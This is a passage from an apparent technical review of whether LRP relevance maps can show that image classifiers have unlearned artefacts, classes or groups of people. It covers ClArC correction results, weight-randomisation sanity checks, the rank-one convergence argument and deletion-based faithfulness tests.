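| ImageNet, uncorrected | 68.7% | 43.5% | 0.63 | 1.07 | 19.6% |
| ImageNet, RRR | 68.6% | 49.6% | 0.55 | 0.62 | 6.8% |
| ImageNet, P-ClArC | 68.3% | 62.6% | 0.37 | 0.30 | 15.9% |
| ImageNet, A-ClArC | 67.7% | 60.9% | 0.49 | 0.47 | 12.2% |
| ImageNet, RR-ClArC | 68.5% | 62.6% | 0.49 | 0.33 | 8.7% |
| CelebA, uncorrected | 93.7% | 82.8% | 0.37 | 0.92 | 13.6% |
| CelebA, RRR | 93.7% | 91.2% | 0.43 | 0.88 | 2.0% |
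| CelebA, P-ClArC | 56.6% | 60.8% | 0.19 | 1.24 | 4.3% |
| CelebA, A-ClArC | 93.0% | 90.4% | 0.44 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| CelebA, RR-ClArC | 93.6% | 92.6% | 0.54 | 0.09 | 2.3% |

For RR-ClArC, the measures are all consistent. Accuracy on artefact images rises by 19 points on ImageNet and 10 on CelebA, the TCAV scores move close to 0.5, and both sensitivity and artefact relevance fall sharply. The timestamp still lowers the network's accuracy by 6 points, so some remaining relevance is expected.

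The other methods don't follow this pattern. On ImageNet, RRR has the lowest artefact relevance, but the timestamp still lowers its accuracy by 19 points. P-ClArC recovers as much accuracy as RR-ClArC but keeps four-fifths of the original relevance. Ranking the methods by their relevance maps puts RRR first and P-ClArC last, which is nearly the opposite of their order by accuracy on stamped images.

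Dreyer and colleagues expected RRR to do well on artefact relevance because it directly penalises input gradients. LRP's basic rule equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, so RRR trains the network on something close to the quantity that the map later measures. Chang and colleagues' maps have the same circularity. Anders and colleagues warn about such penalties because other researchers have made networks produce almost arbitrary attribution maps without changing the networks' predictions.

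EfficientNet-B0 shows the opposite failure. A-ClArC raised its accuracy on stamped images from 53.2% to 69.9%, within 1.5 points of its accuracy on clean ones, so the timestamp had almost stopped causing mistakes. But artefact relevance barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.9%. One possible reason is that a map explains one logit, while a prediction depends on the differences between logits. If the timestamp adds 2 to the score of every class, each class's map places 2 on the timestamp, but removing it changes no prediction. A-ClArC only trains a network not to use the artefact to distinguish between classes, so it can leave such shared contributions in place. A map of the difference between two logits would cancel them out.

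Another possible reason is the propagation rule. Dreyer and colleagues used a composite of rules that includes z-plus, which can still give relevance to a timestamp that the network detects and then cancels out. Comparing maps drawn with several rules would test this.

The two scores based on the CAV aren't a safe replacement for the map. TCAV counts only the sign of each effect, so large effects with opposite signs can look like no effect. For EfficientNet-B0 on CelebA, RRR reached an almost perfect TCAV score of 0.504, but the average size of the effect was still 1.09, down from 1.47. Sensitivity avoids that problem but covers only one direction in activation space. RR-ClArC reduced the same network's sensitivity to 0.00, while artefact relevance fell only from 26.1% to 21.3%. The network may still use the collar through other directions, or the relevance may belong to something else in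 the same region, such as the neck.

The CelebA results are weaker evidence. The collars were already in the photos, so the images with collars show different people from the rest of the test set, and a difference in accuracy may have causes other than the collars. The masks also depend on LRP, because Dreyer and colleagues made them by thresholding LRP maps of the CAV.

Low artefact relevance can also come from a damaged network. When Dreyer and colleagues strengthened the RR-ClArC penalty, accuracy on artefact images rose up to a point and then fell. Artefact relevance was lowest near that turning point. With stronger penalties, the relevance maps for two datasets stopped making sense.

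### Artefacts without a location

The other two planted artefacts cover the whole image. Dreyer and colleagues brightened a fifth of the training images from one age group in a dataset for estimating children's ages from hand X-rays. In a dataset for classifying skin lesions, they hid a text message in the lowest-order bits of the pixel values, where people can hardly see it.

Artefact relevance can't measure whether a network has unlearned brightness, because the mask covers every pixel and the score is 100% for every network, before and after unlearning. Dreyer and colleagues therefore don't report it. RR-ClArC raised VGG-16's accuracy on brightened X-rays from 49.8% to 77.7%, close to its 78.8% on normal ones, and reduced the network's sensitivity from 5.58 to 0.44. RRR left the accuracy at 49.8%, since a penalty on the whole image can't separate brightness from the bones.

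The relevance maps help a little. The uncorrected networks assigned much of their relevance to the background, and RR-ClArC moved it towards the hand. But a pixel on a finger carries information about both the bone and the brightness, and the map gives it only one relevance value. The map could therefore stay the same if the network switched from using the finger's brightness to using its shape.

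Some artefacts have no particular position in the image but can still be located in its colour channels. Anders and colleagues coloured a fifth of the handwritten digits in one class and kept the relevance of the red, green and blue channels separate. For blue digits, most of the relevance in a map of the CAV was on the red and green channels, which change when a white digit turns blue. Heatmaps often add the three channels together, which would have hidden this.

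Testing a network's predictions can show whether it still uses a feature, even when that feature has no particular location in the image. One can compare the predictions for the same X-ray with and without the brightening, or for the same digit in white and in blue. An auditor checking whether a network has forgotten a painter's style or the colour cast of one hospital's microscope should rely on such pairs more than on a heatmap.

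### Suppressing more than the artefact

P-ClArC assumes that images without the artefact hardly vary along v, so that the projection barely changes them. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues found in *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) that this is often false. In a skin-lesion network, the direction for bright reflections also responded strongly to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. Suppressing three natural artefacts (reflections, band-aids and skin markers) reduced accuracy on clean images from 83.3% to 61.0% for ResNet-18, from 79.5% to 63.8% for VGG-16 and from 85.3% to 51.5% for EfficientNet-B0.

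Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC) applies the projection only under certain conditions, such as when a detector finds the artefact or when the network predicts the class associated with it. With both conditions, clean accuracy returned to 83.0%, 79.2% and 84.4%.

Bareeva and colleagues made a sharper comparison possible by planting an artefact in a two-class version of FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset of cartoon birds. They inserted a green box into a third of the class 0 training images and relabelled those images as class 1, so the networks learned to predict class 1 whenever the box was present. The R-ClArC rows below use both conditions.

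| Network | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, images with the box | Artefact relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, uncorrected | 98.8% | 12.1% | 28.6% |
| ResNet-18, P-ClArC | 40.1% | 100.0% | 17.9% |
| ResNet-18, R-ClArC | 97.6% | 97.0% | 18.4% |
| VGG-16, uncorrected | 98.8% | 27.3% | 22.7% |
| VGG-16, P-ClArC | 59.9% | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| VGG-16, R-ClArC | 98.8% | 27.3% | 11.3% |

After P-ClArC, the ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images is below 50% in a two-class task, although two other results suggest that it has forgotten the box. It classifies every image with the box correctly, and artefact relevance has fallen by more than a third. Bareeva and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to an overlap between the direction for the box and features of class 1, so that suppressing this direction pushes ordinary class 1 birds towards class 0. The reported accuracies and F1 scores match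 those of a network that predicts class 0 for every image. All the test images with the box belong to class 0, which would explain the perfect score on them.

After P-ClArC, the VGG-16 scores match those of a network that always answers class 1. VGG-16 gets every image with the box wrong, and the share of relevance on the box has halved. That share fell in both networks, although one now always gives the answer that the box used to trigger and the other never gives it.

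On VGG-16, R-ClArC halved artefact relevance but did not change accuracy on either set of images. The projection applied only when the network had already predicted class 1, and the corrected network then predicted class 1 again, although it computed that answer differently. An auditor who saw only the two maps would report that the network relied on the box half as much, but the box caused misclassifications as often as before.

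Bareeva and colleagues note that suppressing a single direction may not be enough to remove an artefact's relevance. Their results also show that this relevance can fall even when unlearning has failed, and that any such test should also measure accuracy on clean images.

### A reproduction with very little data

The studies above come from overlapping teams, several of whose members also developed LRP. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, reimplemented P-ClArC and RR-ClArC and tested them under harder conditions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five datasets, four of them in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class had the artefact value typical of that class. In the asymmetric version, only one class was skewed. In both versions, they trained each network on 800 images, with only eight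 images for each combination of class and artefact that broke the pattern.

They measured average group accuracy, which gives each of the four combinations of class and artefact equal weight. Their comparison included Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), developed by Bender and colleagues. CFKD alters images until the network's prediction changes, has a teacher check whether the true class has changed too, and adds the images where it hasn't to the training data. The comparison also included DFR and Group DRO, which rebalance the groups during fine-tuning and don't use explanations.

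| Dataset (artefact) | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | Better of DFR and Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% | 61.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 85.2% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Smiling, symmetric (watermark opacity) | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% | 64.0% |
| Blond, symmetric (gender) | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% | 73.1% |
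| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% | 77.2% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric (hospital colour cast) | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% | 72.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Follicles (size) | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 82.7% |

RR-ClArC improved eight of the nine results and P-ClArC improved all nine, so the basic finding holds outside the original team. The gains were large when the artefact was background brightness but almost disappeared when it was gender, which a network can recognise from many features at once. CFKD was best in six cases, but its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which Delzer and Bender use in place of a human expert. The other methods had no comparable help.

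The results are also unstable. The ClArC methods need labels for which images contain the artefact. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters relevance maps to find groups of images that the network handles similarly. On symmetric Squares, these labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. On Follicles, its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's. Delzer and Bender chose settings using a validation set that usually had only two images for each rare group, so a single image could change a group's validation accuracy by 50 percentage points.

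Relevance maps were often poor at finding the artefact. For gender, the clusters were unusable. For the smiling faces, only 20% of the labels in one rare group were correct. In the tissue images of Camelyon17, a few samples had a black bar across them, and the maps clustered by the bar instead of the colour cast. Clear heatmaps didn't reliably produce good clusters, while less readable ones for Squares worked well. Delzer and Bender didn't measure artefact relevance after the corrections, so their study can't show whether maps would have revealed the cases where unlearning failed.

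### From artefacts to classes and people

Making a network forget how to count people at the harbour is close to artefact unlearning, because a person has a location in the image and the right answer without the person is known. One could paste people into empty frames, check whether the count changes, and compare the result with the pasted people's share of relevance. The experiments with timestamps and boxes suggest also testing frames without people, to detect a network that has stopped counting altogether.

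Class unlearning has no such pairs, because one cannot erase the trout from a photograph and keep the rest of the evidence, as one can with a timestamp. A network that has forgotten the timestamp should still answer "trout" for a stamped photograph of a trout, but once it has forgotten trout, the photograph has no correct answer, and only retrained models can show what a reasonable one looks like. Overlap is also likely to be worse between two classes than between the green box and the class of birds that Bareeva and colleagues studied, since similar classes shared many of their most relevant neurons in Chang and colleagues' networks.

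Adding a large negative constant to the logit for "trout" is enough to stop a network from ever predicting trout. This shortcut can't remove the effect of an artefact such as a timestamp, because the constant changes the logit equally for images with and without one. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) found this kind of shortcut in practice. After some unlearning procedures, the bias terms in the final layer were so abnormal for the forgotten classes that anyone inspecting the layer could easily identify those classes. Standard accuracy measures didn't detect the shortcut. A relevance map may not reveal it either, or may change for the wrong reason, depending on how the software treats bias terms. Because the shortcut doesn't work on planted artefacts, success with them can't show that a map would reveal it.

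A model made to forget one group of people may assign them to another group instead. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) made CLIP, a model that matches images with text, forget the category of young women. With two of the methods tested, the heatmap response for a young woman's face disappeared completely, and CLIP assigned the face to older women. The paper attributes this to the two groups being next to each other in the embedding space. These heatmaps aren't evidence about LRP, but a relevance map for the forgotten category would also miss the reassignment, since it explains only that category's score. Detecting the reassignment would also require the maps and scores for the remaining categories.

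## Whether the map depends on the weights that unlearning changes

In the timestamp experiments, one method of artefact unlearning almost stopped EfficientNet-B0 from misclassifying stamped photographs, yet the timestamp kept its full share of relevance. Another possible reason is that the relevance map hardly depended on the layers the method had retrained. If an attribution method doesn't respond to the edited weights, the maps from before and after the edit will match whether unlearning succeeded or failed.

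### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test of whether a map depends on a network's weights in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the map again. The random network has lost everything it learned, so a map that looks the same cannot depend on what the network learned.

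They ran the test in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomised the output layer first, then worked down towards the input, drawing a new map at each step. In the other, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest trained, which shows how much a map depends on each layer. They compared maps using rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches and equals 1 for identical maps.

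Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, produced nearly the same map no matter how much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LRP, but they tested gradient times input, which gives the same map as LRP's basic rule in a ReLU network. The outline of a bird was still visible in that map after they randomised several blocks of an image classifier, but the signed scores lost almost all correlation with the original ones as soon as the top layers were randomised.

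The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel by a gradient. A pixel of zero scores zero under any weights, and a large pixel value tends to get a large score, positive or negative. Changing the weights mostly changes the signs of the scores, so taking absolute values before comparing two maps discards most of the evidence that the network changed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a similar bird outline surviving in LRP maps.

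In a second test, which resembles a common unlearning method, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Gradient times input maps still showed a recognisable digit, although the signs of the values had changed. Unlearning a class by training on random labels could therefore leave a map that still shows the object clearly, even if the network no longer connects the object with its class.

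Passing the test doesn't make a map correct. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient. It also recommends repeating the test with several random draws, since two maps can resemble each other by accident.

### Why later layers can lose their influence

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the test to LRP and other methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. Most of these methods, including LRP with the z-plus rule, gave nearly the same map after the later layers were replaced with random ones. Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the earlier code for Guided Backpropagation, but the method failed their version of the test too.

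Their explanation starts by writing LRP as a chain of matrices. Let r_l be the list of relevance scores in layer l, with the input as layer 0, and let Z_l contain the shares that pass relevance from layer l down to layer l − 1. Then

r_0 = Z_1 Z_2 … Z_n · r_n = C · r_n.

Under the z-plus rule, no share is negative. Each column of the product C is the map that results from placing one unit of relevance on one neuron at the top. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with weighted mixtures of the old ones, so they become more alike. In the limit, they all point in the same direction c, which makes C a rank-one matrix, C = cγᵀ. For any starting relevance v,

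C · v = c · (γᵀv).

The term in brackets is a single number, so the later layers can change the size or sign of the map but not its pattern.

For example, suppose every layer has two neurons and uses the same shares:

Z = [0.6 0.3; 0.4 0.7].

The first column means that the first neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the person side of the layer below and 40% to the bicycle side. The table shows how much of one unit of relevance reaches the person after each number of layers, depending on where it started.

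| Layers passed | Started on neuron 1 | Started on neuron 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.390 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.417 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.433 | 0.425 | 0.008 |

Suppose neuron 1 starts with a relevance of 8 and neuron 2 with 2, and unlearning disconnects neuron 1 from the output, reducing its starting relevance to 0. After four layers, the person's score falls from 4.32 to 0.85 and the bicycle's from 5.68 to 1.15. The person's share falls only from 43.2% to 42.5%, although the edit removed the neuron that supplied 80% of the score. The edit is visible only in the raw totals, which fall from 10 to 2. If the software scales each map to its own maximum, the maps from before and after unlearning look almost identical.

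Negative shares can prevent this convergence. With the matrix [2 −1; −1 2], whose columns also sum to one, the starting points (1, 0) and (0, 1) give (2, −1) and (−1, 2) after one layer, and (5, −4) and (−4, 5) after two, so the difference between the maps grows. The basic rule allows negative shares, so later layers keep their influence, but large scores of opposite sign can make its maps noisy.

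The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal when their neurons share no inputs. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the theorem doesn't establish how close their matrix products come to rank one. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated a chain of non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers, and the columns became identical up to rounding error after about seven multiplications. They also measured the effect in trained networks.

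### Measuring the loss

To see how much the later layers matter, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, v₁ and v₂, and propagated both towards the input. They then computed the cosine similarity of the resulting relevance vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = aᵀb / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖),

which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. They used 200 images and five random vectors for each. This measure, which they call cosine similarity convergence, doesn't change the network's weights or activations at all.

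Every method tested except the basic rule and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99. The z-plus rule was among the fastest to converge, and its median was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The alpha-beta rule also converged with the common setting α = 2, β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier.

DeepLIFT compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. It handles positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well. The theory predicts this failure, so the result is good evidence that they had found the cause. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that the maps from DeepLIFT, and from all the tested methods that leave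 gradients unmodified, change when the weights are randomized.

They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a randomly chosen class. For the converging methods, the SSIM was very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one image, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. This matters for class unlearning because a map that would look the same for any class can't show an auditor what happened to the evidence for one particular class.

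Composites do better on some networks. Sixt and colleagues tested one that used the basic rule in the fully connected layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the maps changed when the network's weights were random, but only coarsely. The upper layers could make one area of the image brighter than another, but they couldn't change which details stood out within an area. On ResNet-50, even this didn't work well, because the global averaging layer sends the same gradient vector to every location of the last convolutional layer, and the filters below it overlap enough to mix relevance across the image.

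If the person and the bicycle stand far apart, the before-and-after check only needs the map to show coarse changes, so such a composite could work on VGG-16. It would be less useful for a rider, whose outline overlaps the bicycle's. The results of Sixt and colleagues also fit the timestamp experiments, in which a composite containing z-plus showed the edits to VGG-16 more clearly than those to EfficientNet-B0, but they did not test EfficientNet, so the connection remains a guess.

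The problem is most serious for edits to the last layers. These edits leave the activations and shares in the layers below unchanged, so a converged map can only change in size or sign. Chang and colleagues edited only one of the last layers, so their z-plus maps for CIFAR-10 may show only a change of sign. Edits to early layers are easier to detect because they change c.

### The defence of LRP

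Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank attribution methods. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions one by one with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Several LRP variants and Guided Backpropagation clearly beat gradient times input on this test, although they do worse than it on the randomisation test.

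One reason they give is that noise improves a method's result on the randomisation test. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If each map is independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. The test would then rate the noise as highly sensitive to the weights, although it contains no information about the network. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the squared difference between normalised maps.

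They also argue that a good map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so the grass should have low relevance both before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron receives equal numbers of large and small activations, and every large one is at least ten times the size of every small one. If the weights are random and the large activations' total contribution is positive, the chance that the small ones contribute more is at most about 3%.

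Shortcut connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the output of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores, and the LRP map barely changed. They separated the relevance by path and found that the part passing through the random layer did change. Most of the relevance went around that layer, so in this case a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

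Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a check of whether randomizing the weights changes a map at all, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change.

Their reply is convincing about the randomisation test, but it leaves much of the case by Sixt and colleagues unanswered. Neither the comparison of maps for two classes nor the cosine measure involves random weights. Shared features can explain why the maps for a cat and a dog overlap, but not why the z-plus maps are nearly identical when the basic rule gives different ones for the same network and image. Noise may exaggerate the differences between the basic rule's maps, but it can't make the z-plus maps more alike.

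Good results on the blurring test don't show that a z-plus map depends on the weights that unlearning changes, either. The map can highlight the main object in a photograph, and hiding that object will usually lower the score of the correct class. The map could therefore do well on the test even if it were the same for every class. An auditor of unlearning needs to know whether the map changes when the network's use of the object changes, but the blurring test compares regions within a single network.

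Together, the two arguments mean that a map unchanged by unlearning has two possible explanations. The network may have kept most of its evidence, or the method may be insensitive to the edited layers. To investigate, the auditor could draw maps for two classes from the original network, using an image that contains both. If those maps match after scaling, the method probably can't show an edit to the output layer. For a network with a single output, like the one at the harbour, the auditor could instead randomise only the layers that unlearning changed.

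### Later tests and explanations

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the randomisation test. To reduce noise, they averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the input before comparing the original and randomised networks. They also randomised the layers from the input upwards, because starting from the output leaves the lower layers trained and still passing on their features.

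Averaging made the gradient-based maps look considerably less sensitive, as expected from the noise argument, but it hardly affected z-plus. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removed most of the noise, then noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

Their other version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the map rises:

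(ξ(randomised map) − ξ(original map)) / ξ(original map).

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the relevance scores, so it is high when the scores are spread over many values. No method was consistently best across the datasets and networks. But the measure can't show whether a map would detect unlearning, because a histogram doesn't record where in the image the scores are. For example, swapping the relevance scores of a person and a bicycle of the same size would leave the entropy unchanged.

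Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, disagree with both sides. In their account, rules that filter out negative terms add up the weights of active neurons, and the sum tends to resemble the input. Randomizing the weights doesn't disturb this process, but other changes to them can. When they set most of the weights in the top layers to zero, the maps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which they think implies that no change to the top layers can affect the maps.

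The experiment is relevant to unlearning methods that set weights to zero, but its pruning was extreme. It kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a linear layer, whereas Chang and colleagues cut about 10% to 25% of the neurons in one layer. The experiment's sparse matrices may also violate the conditions of the rank-one theorem, because neurons with so few connections may share no inputs. The result shows that z-plus maps can change after drastic pruning, but it does not refute the theorem or show that the maps change after a typical unlearning edit.

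Zheng and colleagues also tested the claim that large activations keep the maps stable. They started the backward pass from either the largest 10% or the smallest 10% of a layer's non-zero activations. For the upper layers, both gave the same map, so large activations can't be the whole explanation. For z-plus, this result also follows from the rank-one argument, since the starting point no longer affects the map after enough layers.

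*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) attributes LRP's low sensitivity to random weights to limits it derives on the size of LRP scores. When the starting relevance is 1, z-plus scores stay between 0 and 1 however large the network's weights are, whereas the corresponding limit for gradients grows with the weights. This can only be part of the explanation, because all the relevance could move from the person to the bicycle without any score leaving that range.

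The limits are more useful for averaging maps over randomly altered copies of an image, such as recoloured copies. With z-plus, about 185 independent copies are enough to bring a region's average share within 10 percentage points of its long-run value with 95% probability. For alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1 in a 16-layer network, the guaranteed range is over three billion times the starting relevance, which is too wide to be useful. Averaging makes a before-and-after comparison steadier, but it cannot restore information about later layers that the rule has lost.

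### What each rule can still detect

The basic rule still has the best support for detecting edits to late layers. Its maps need to keep their positive and negative signs, and comparing them requires an estimate of the noise, for example from several networks fine-tuned on the original labels. The epsilon rule should behave similarly when ε is small, since it then divides relevance into almost the same shares. A large ε would need to be tested separately.

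The z-plus rule is unsuitable for checking unlearning when it is applied in every layer of a deep network. An auditor can learn something from the raw total and its sign, but can already get both from the logit. The usual alpha-beta setting has nearly the same problem. Raising α and β helps on some networks but adds noise.

Sixt and colleagues didn't measure the gamma rule, but it approaches z-plus as γ grows, so the risk should grow with γ and with the number of layers that use the rule. Binder and colleagues used a composite on VGG-16, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01 and the basic rule in the dense layers. Much of the map's visible structure remained after they randomised the upper layers. That may be correct, given what the lower layers preserve, but it means the outline alone isn't enough to detect the edit.

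None of these experiments covers the LRP rules for transformers. Transformers also have shortcut connections around their layers, so parts of a map may correctly stay the same after an edit to the weights. Each model and set of rules needs its own test of whether the rest of the map changes.

### Different maps for the same function

A map can also change when the network's behaviour hasn't. An attribution method has implementation invariance if it produces the same map for any two networks that return the same output for every input. Many LRP rules lack this property. For example, the z-plus rule produced different maps for two such networks, one that detects people and then subtracts them and one that never detects them.

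With only two hidden neurons, different rules can even point to opposite changes. Write a for the person and b for the bicycle, as before. The original network has

h₁ = 3a + b, h₂ = a, and y = h₁ − h₂ = 2a + b.

An edit changes the incoming weights so that

h₁ = 2a + 2b, h₂ = b, and y = h₁ − h₂ = 2a + b.

Each frame gets the same score from both networks, and painting out the person lowers that score by 2. When both objects are present, h₁ = 4, h₂ = 1 and y = 3 in each network. The table shows the maps produced by applying each rule at the output and the basic rule below it.

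| Rule at the output | Original: person, bicycle | Edited: person, bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.14, 0.86 | 1.71, 1.29 |
| Z-plus | 2.25, 0.75 | 1.50, 1.50 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.50, 1.50 | 3.00, 0.00 |

The person's share falls from 75% to 50% under z-plus and rises from 50% to 100% under alpha-beta. The network has neither partly forgotten the person, as the first change suggests, nor come to rely on the person alone, as the second does. The rules disagree because z-plus ignores the subtraction of h₂, while alpha-beta with these settings exaggerates both the positive and the negative contributions.

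The basic rule gives the same map both times because here it equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function the network computes. A composite of rules generally doesn't guarantee this.

Fine-tuning could cause such a change by accident, since many combinations of weights can give almost the same outputs. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects LRP maps after unlearning. Training the original network further on its original labels would give an estimate, provided its outputs stay nearly the same.

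Software can also replace a network with an equivalent one before drawing the map. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan assume that the software has merged these layers into the ones that follow, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The map may still depend on whether the layers were merged, so an auditor should merge them in both the original and unlearned networks or in neither.

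## Whether highlighted regions are what the model uses

An attribution map can respond to every layer that unlearning changed and still highlight a part of the image that the model does not use. The most direct test of whether a highlighted region matters is to change it and see how the output changes. Such tests measure faithfulness, which is how well the map matches what the model's output depends on.

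### Deleting what the map highlights

In pixel flipping, the experimenter replaces the region with the highest relevance, records the output, replaces the next region and continues down the ranking. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. A common summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop over the first L steps:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_{k=0}^{L} [f(x) − f(x without its k most relevant regions)].

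Suppose a network classifies a picture made of three regions with a confidence of 0.9. Removing the regions one at a time in the order given by one map lowers the confidence to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the AOPC is (0 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8)/4 ≈ 0.53. Removing them in the opposite order lowers it to 0.85, 0.7 and 0.1, so the AOPC is about 0.26.

Deletion curves track the model's confidence as the most relevant regions are removed first, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion curves start from an empty image and restore the most relevant regions first, so a larger area is better. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) recommend comparing the results with a random order, which shows what an uninformative map would achieve, and with the most damaging order found by brute-force search.

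Remove-and-retrain takes the pixels that a relevance map ranks highest in each training image, replaces them with the average colour, and trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network does much worse than one trained after random deletions, the map found important pixels. Arras and colleagues object that this tests a different network from the one the map explains. An auditor of unlearning wants to know what the edited network uses, and a newly trained one may rely on something else.

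### How LRP performs

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) compared LRP with 11 other methods on ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images that the networks classified with high confidence. Its version of LRP used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, z-plus in the convolutional layers and z^B for the pixels.

They computed each map for 100 noisy copies of an image and recorded which pixels were among the most relevant K% in each copy. They certified a pixel if it fell on the same side of that cutoff in significantly more than 75% of the copies. A certified pixel cannot cross the cutoff in the smoothed map unless the whole image changes by at least a certain Euclidean distance. For noise with σ = 0.15, that distance is 0.15 · Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.10, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

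At the level of input pixels, LRP had the second-highest share of certified pixels, after RISE, which covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting scores. The other four methods that work backwards through the network had almost no certified pixels. When Anani and colleagues deleted certified pixels from images given to a ResNet-18, confidence dropped most steeply at first with the LRP and RISE maps. They conclude that these two methods offer the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness. They did not run LRP on their vision transformer, but AttnLRP had done well on a similar deletion test.

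The robustness result is less useful for unlearning than it may seem, because it concerns small changes to the image, whereas unlearning changes the weights. A map that hardly depends on the later layers could also be very stable under noise, and z-plus is prone to producing such maps.

The localisation test gives some reassurance. Anani and colleagues arranged four photographs from different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the certified top K% lay in the photograph of the explained class. A map that was the same for every class would average 25%. LRP came close to a perfect score at K = 10%, so this composite of rules does respond to the class, at least coarsely enough to pick out one photograph in four. (At K = 50% a perfect score is impossible if every pixel is certified, because the top half of the grid is twice as large as one photograph.)

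Deletion tests also need adjusting after class unlearning. If the edited network gives the forgotten class a probability near zero, deleting pixels can't lower it much further, so every map will produce a flat curve. Measuring the logit instead of the probability avoids this.

### Tests with a known answer

Arras and colleagues avoided deletion by building CLEVR-XAI, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes. Each of its 10,000 images shows three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. The set has 39,761 questions about an attribute of one object, such as its colour, and 100,000 that can involve several objects. A mask marks the objects needed for each answer. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of relevance inside the mask. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the most relevant pixels that fall inside the mask, using as many pixels as the mask contains. If the mask has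 500 pixels and 400 of the 500 most relevant pixels lie in it, the rank accuracy is 0.8.

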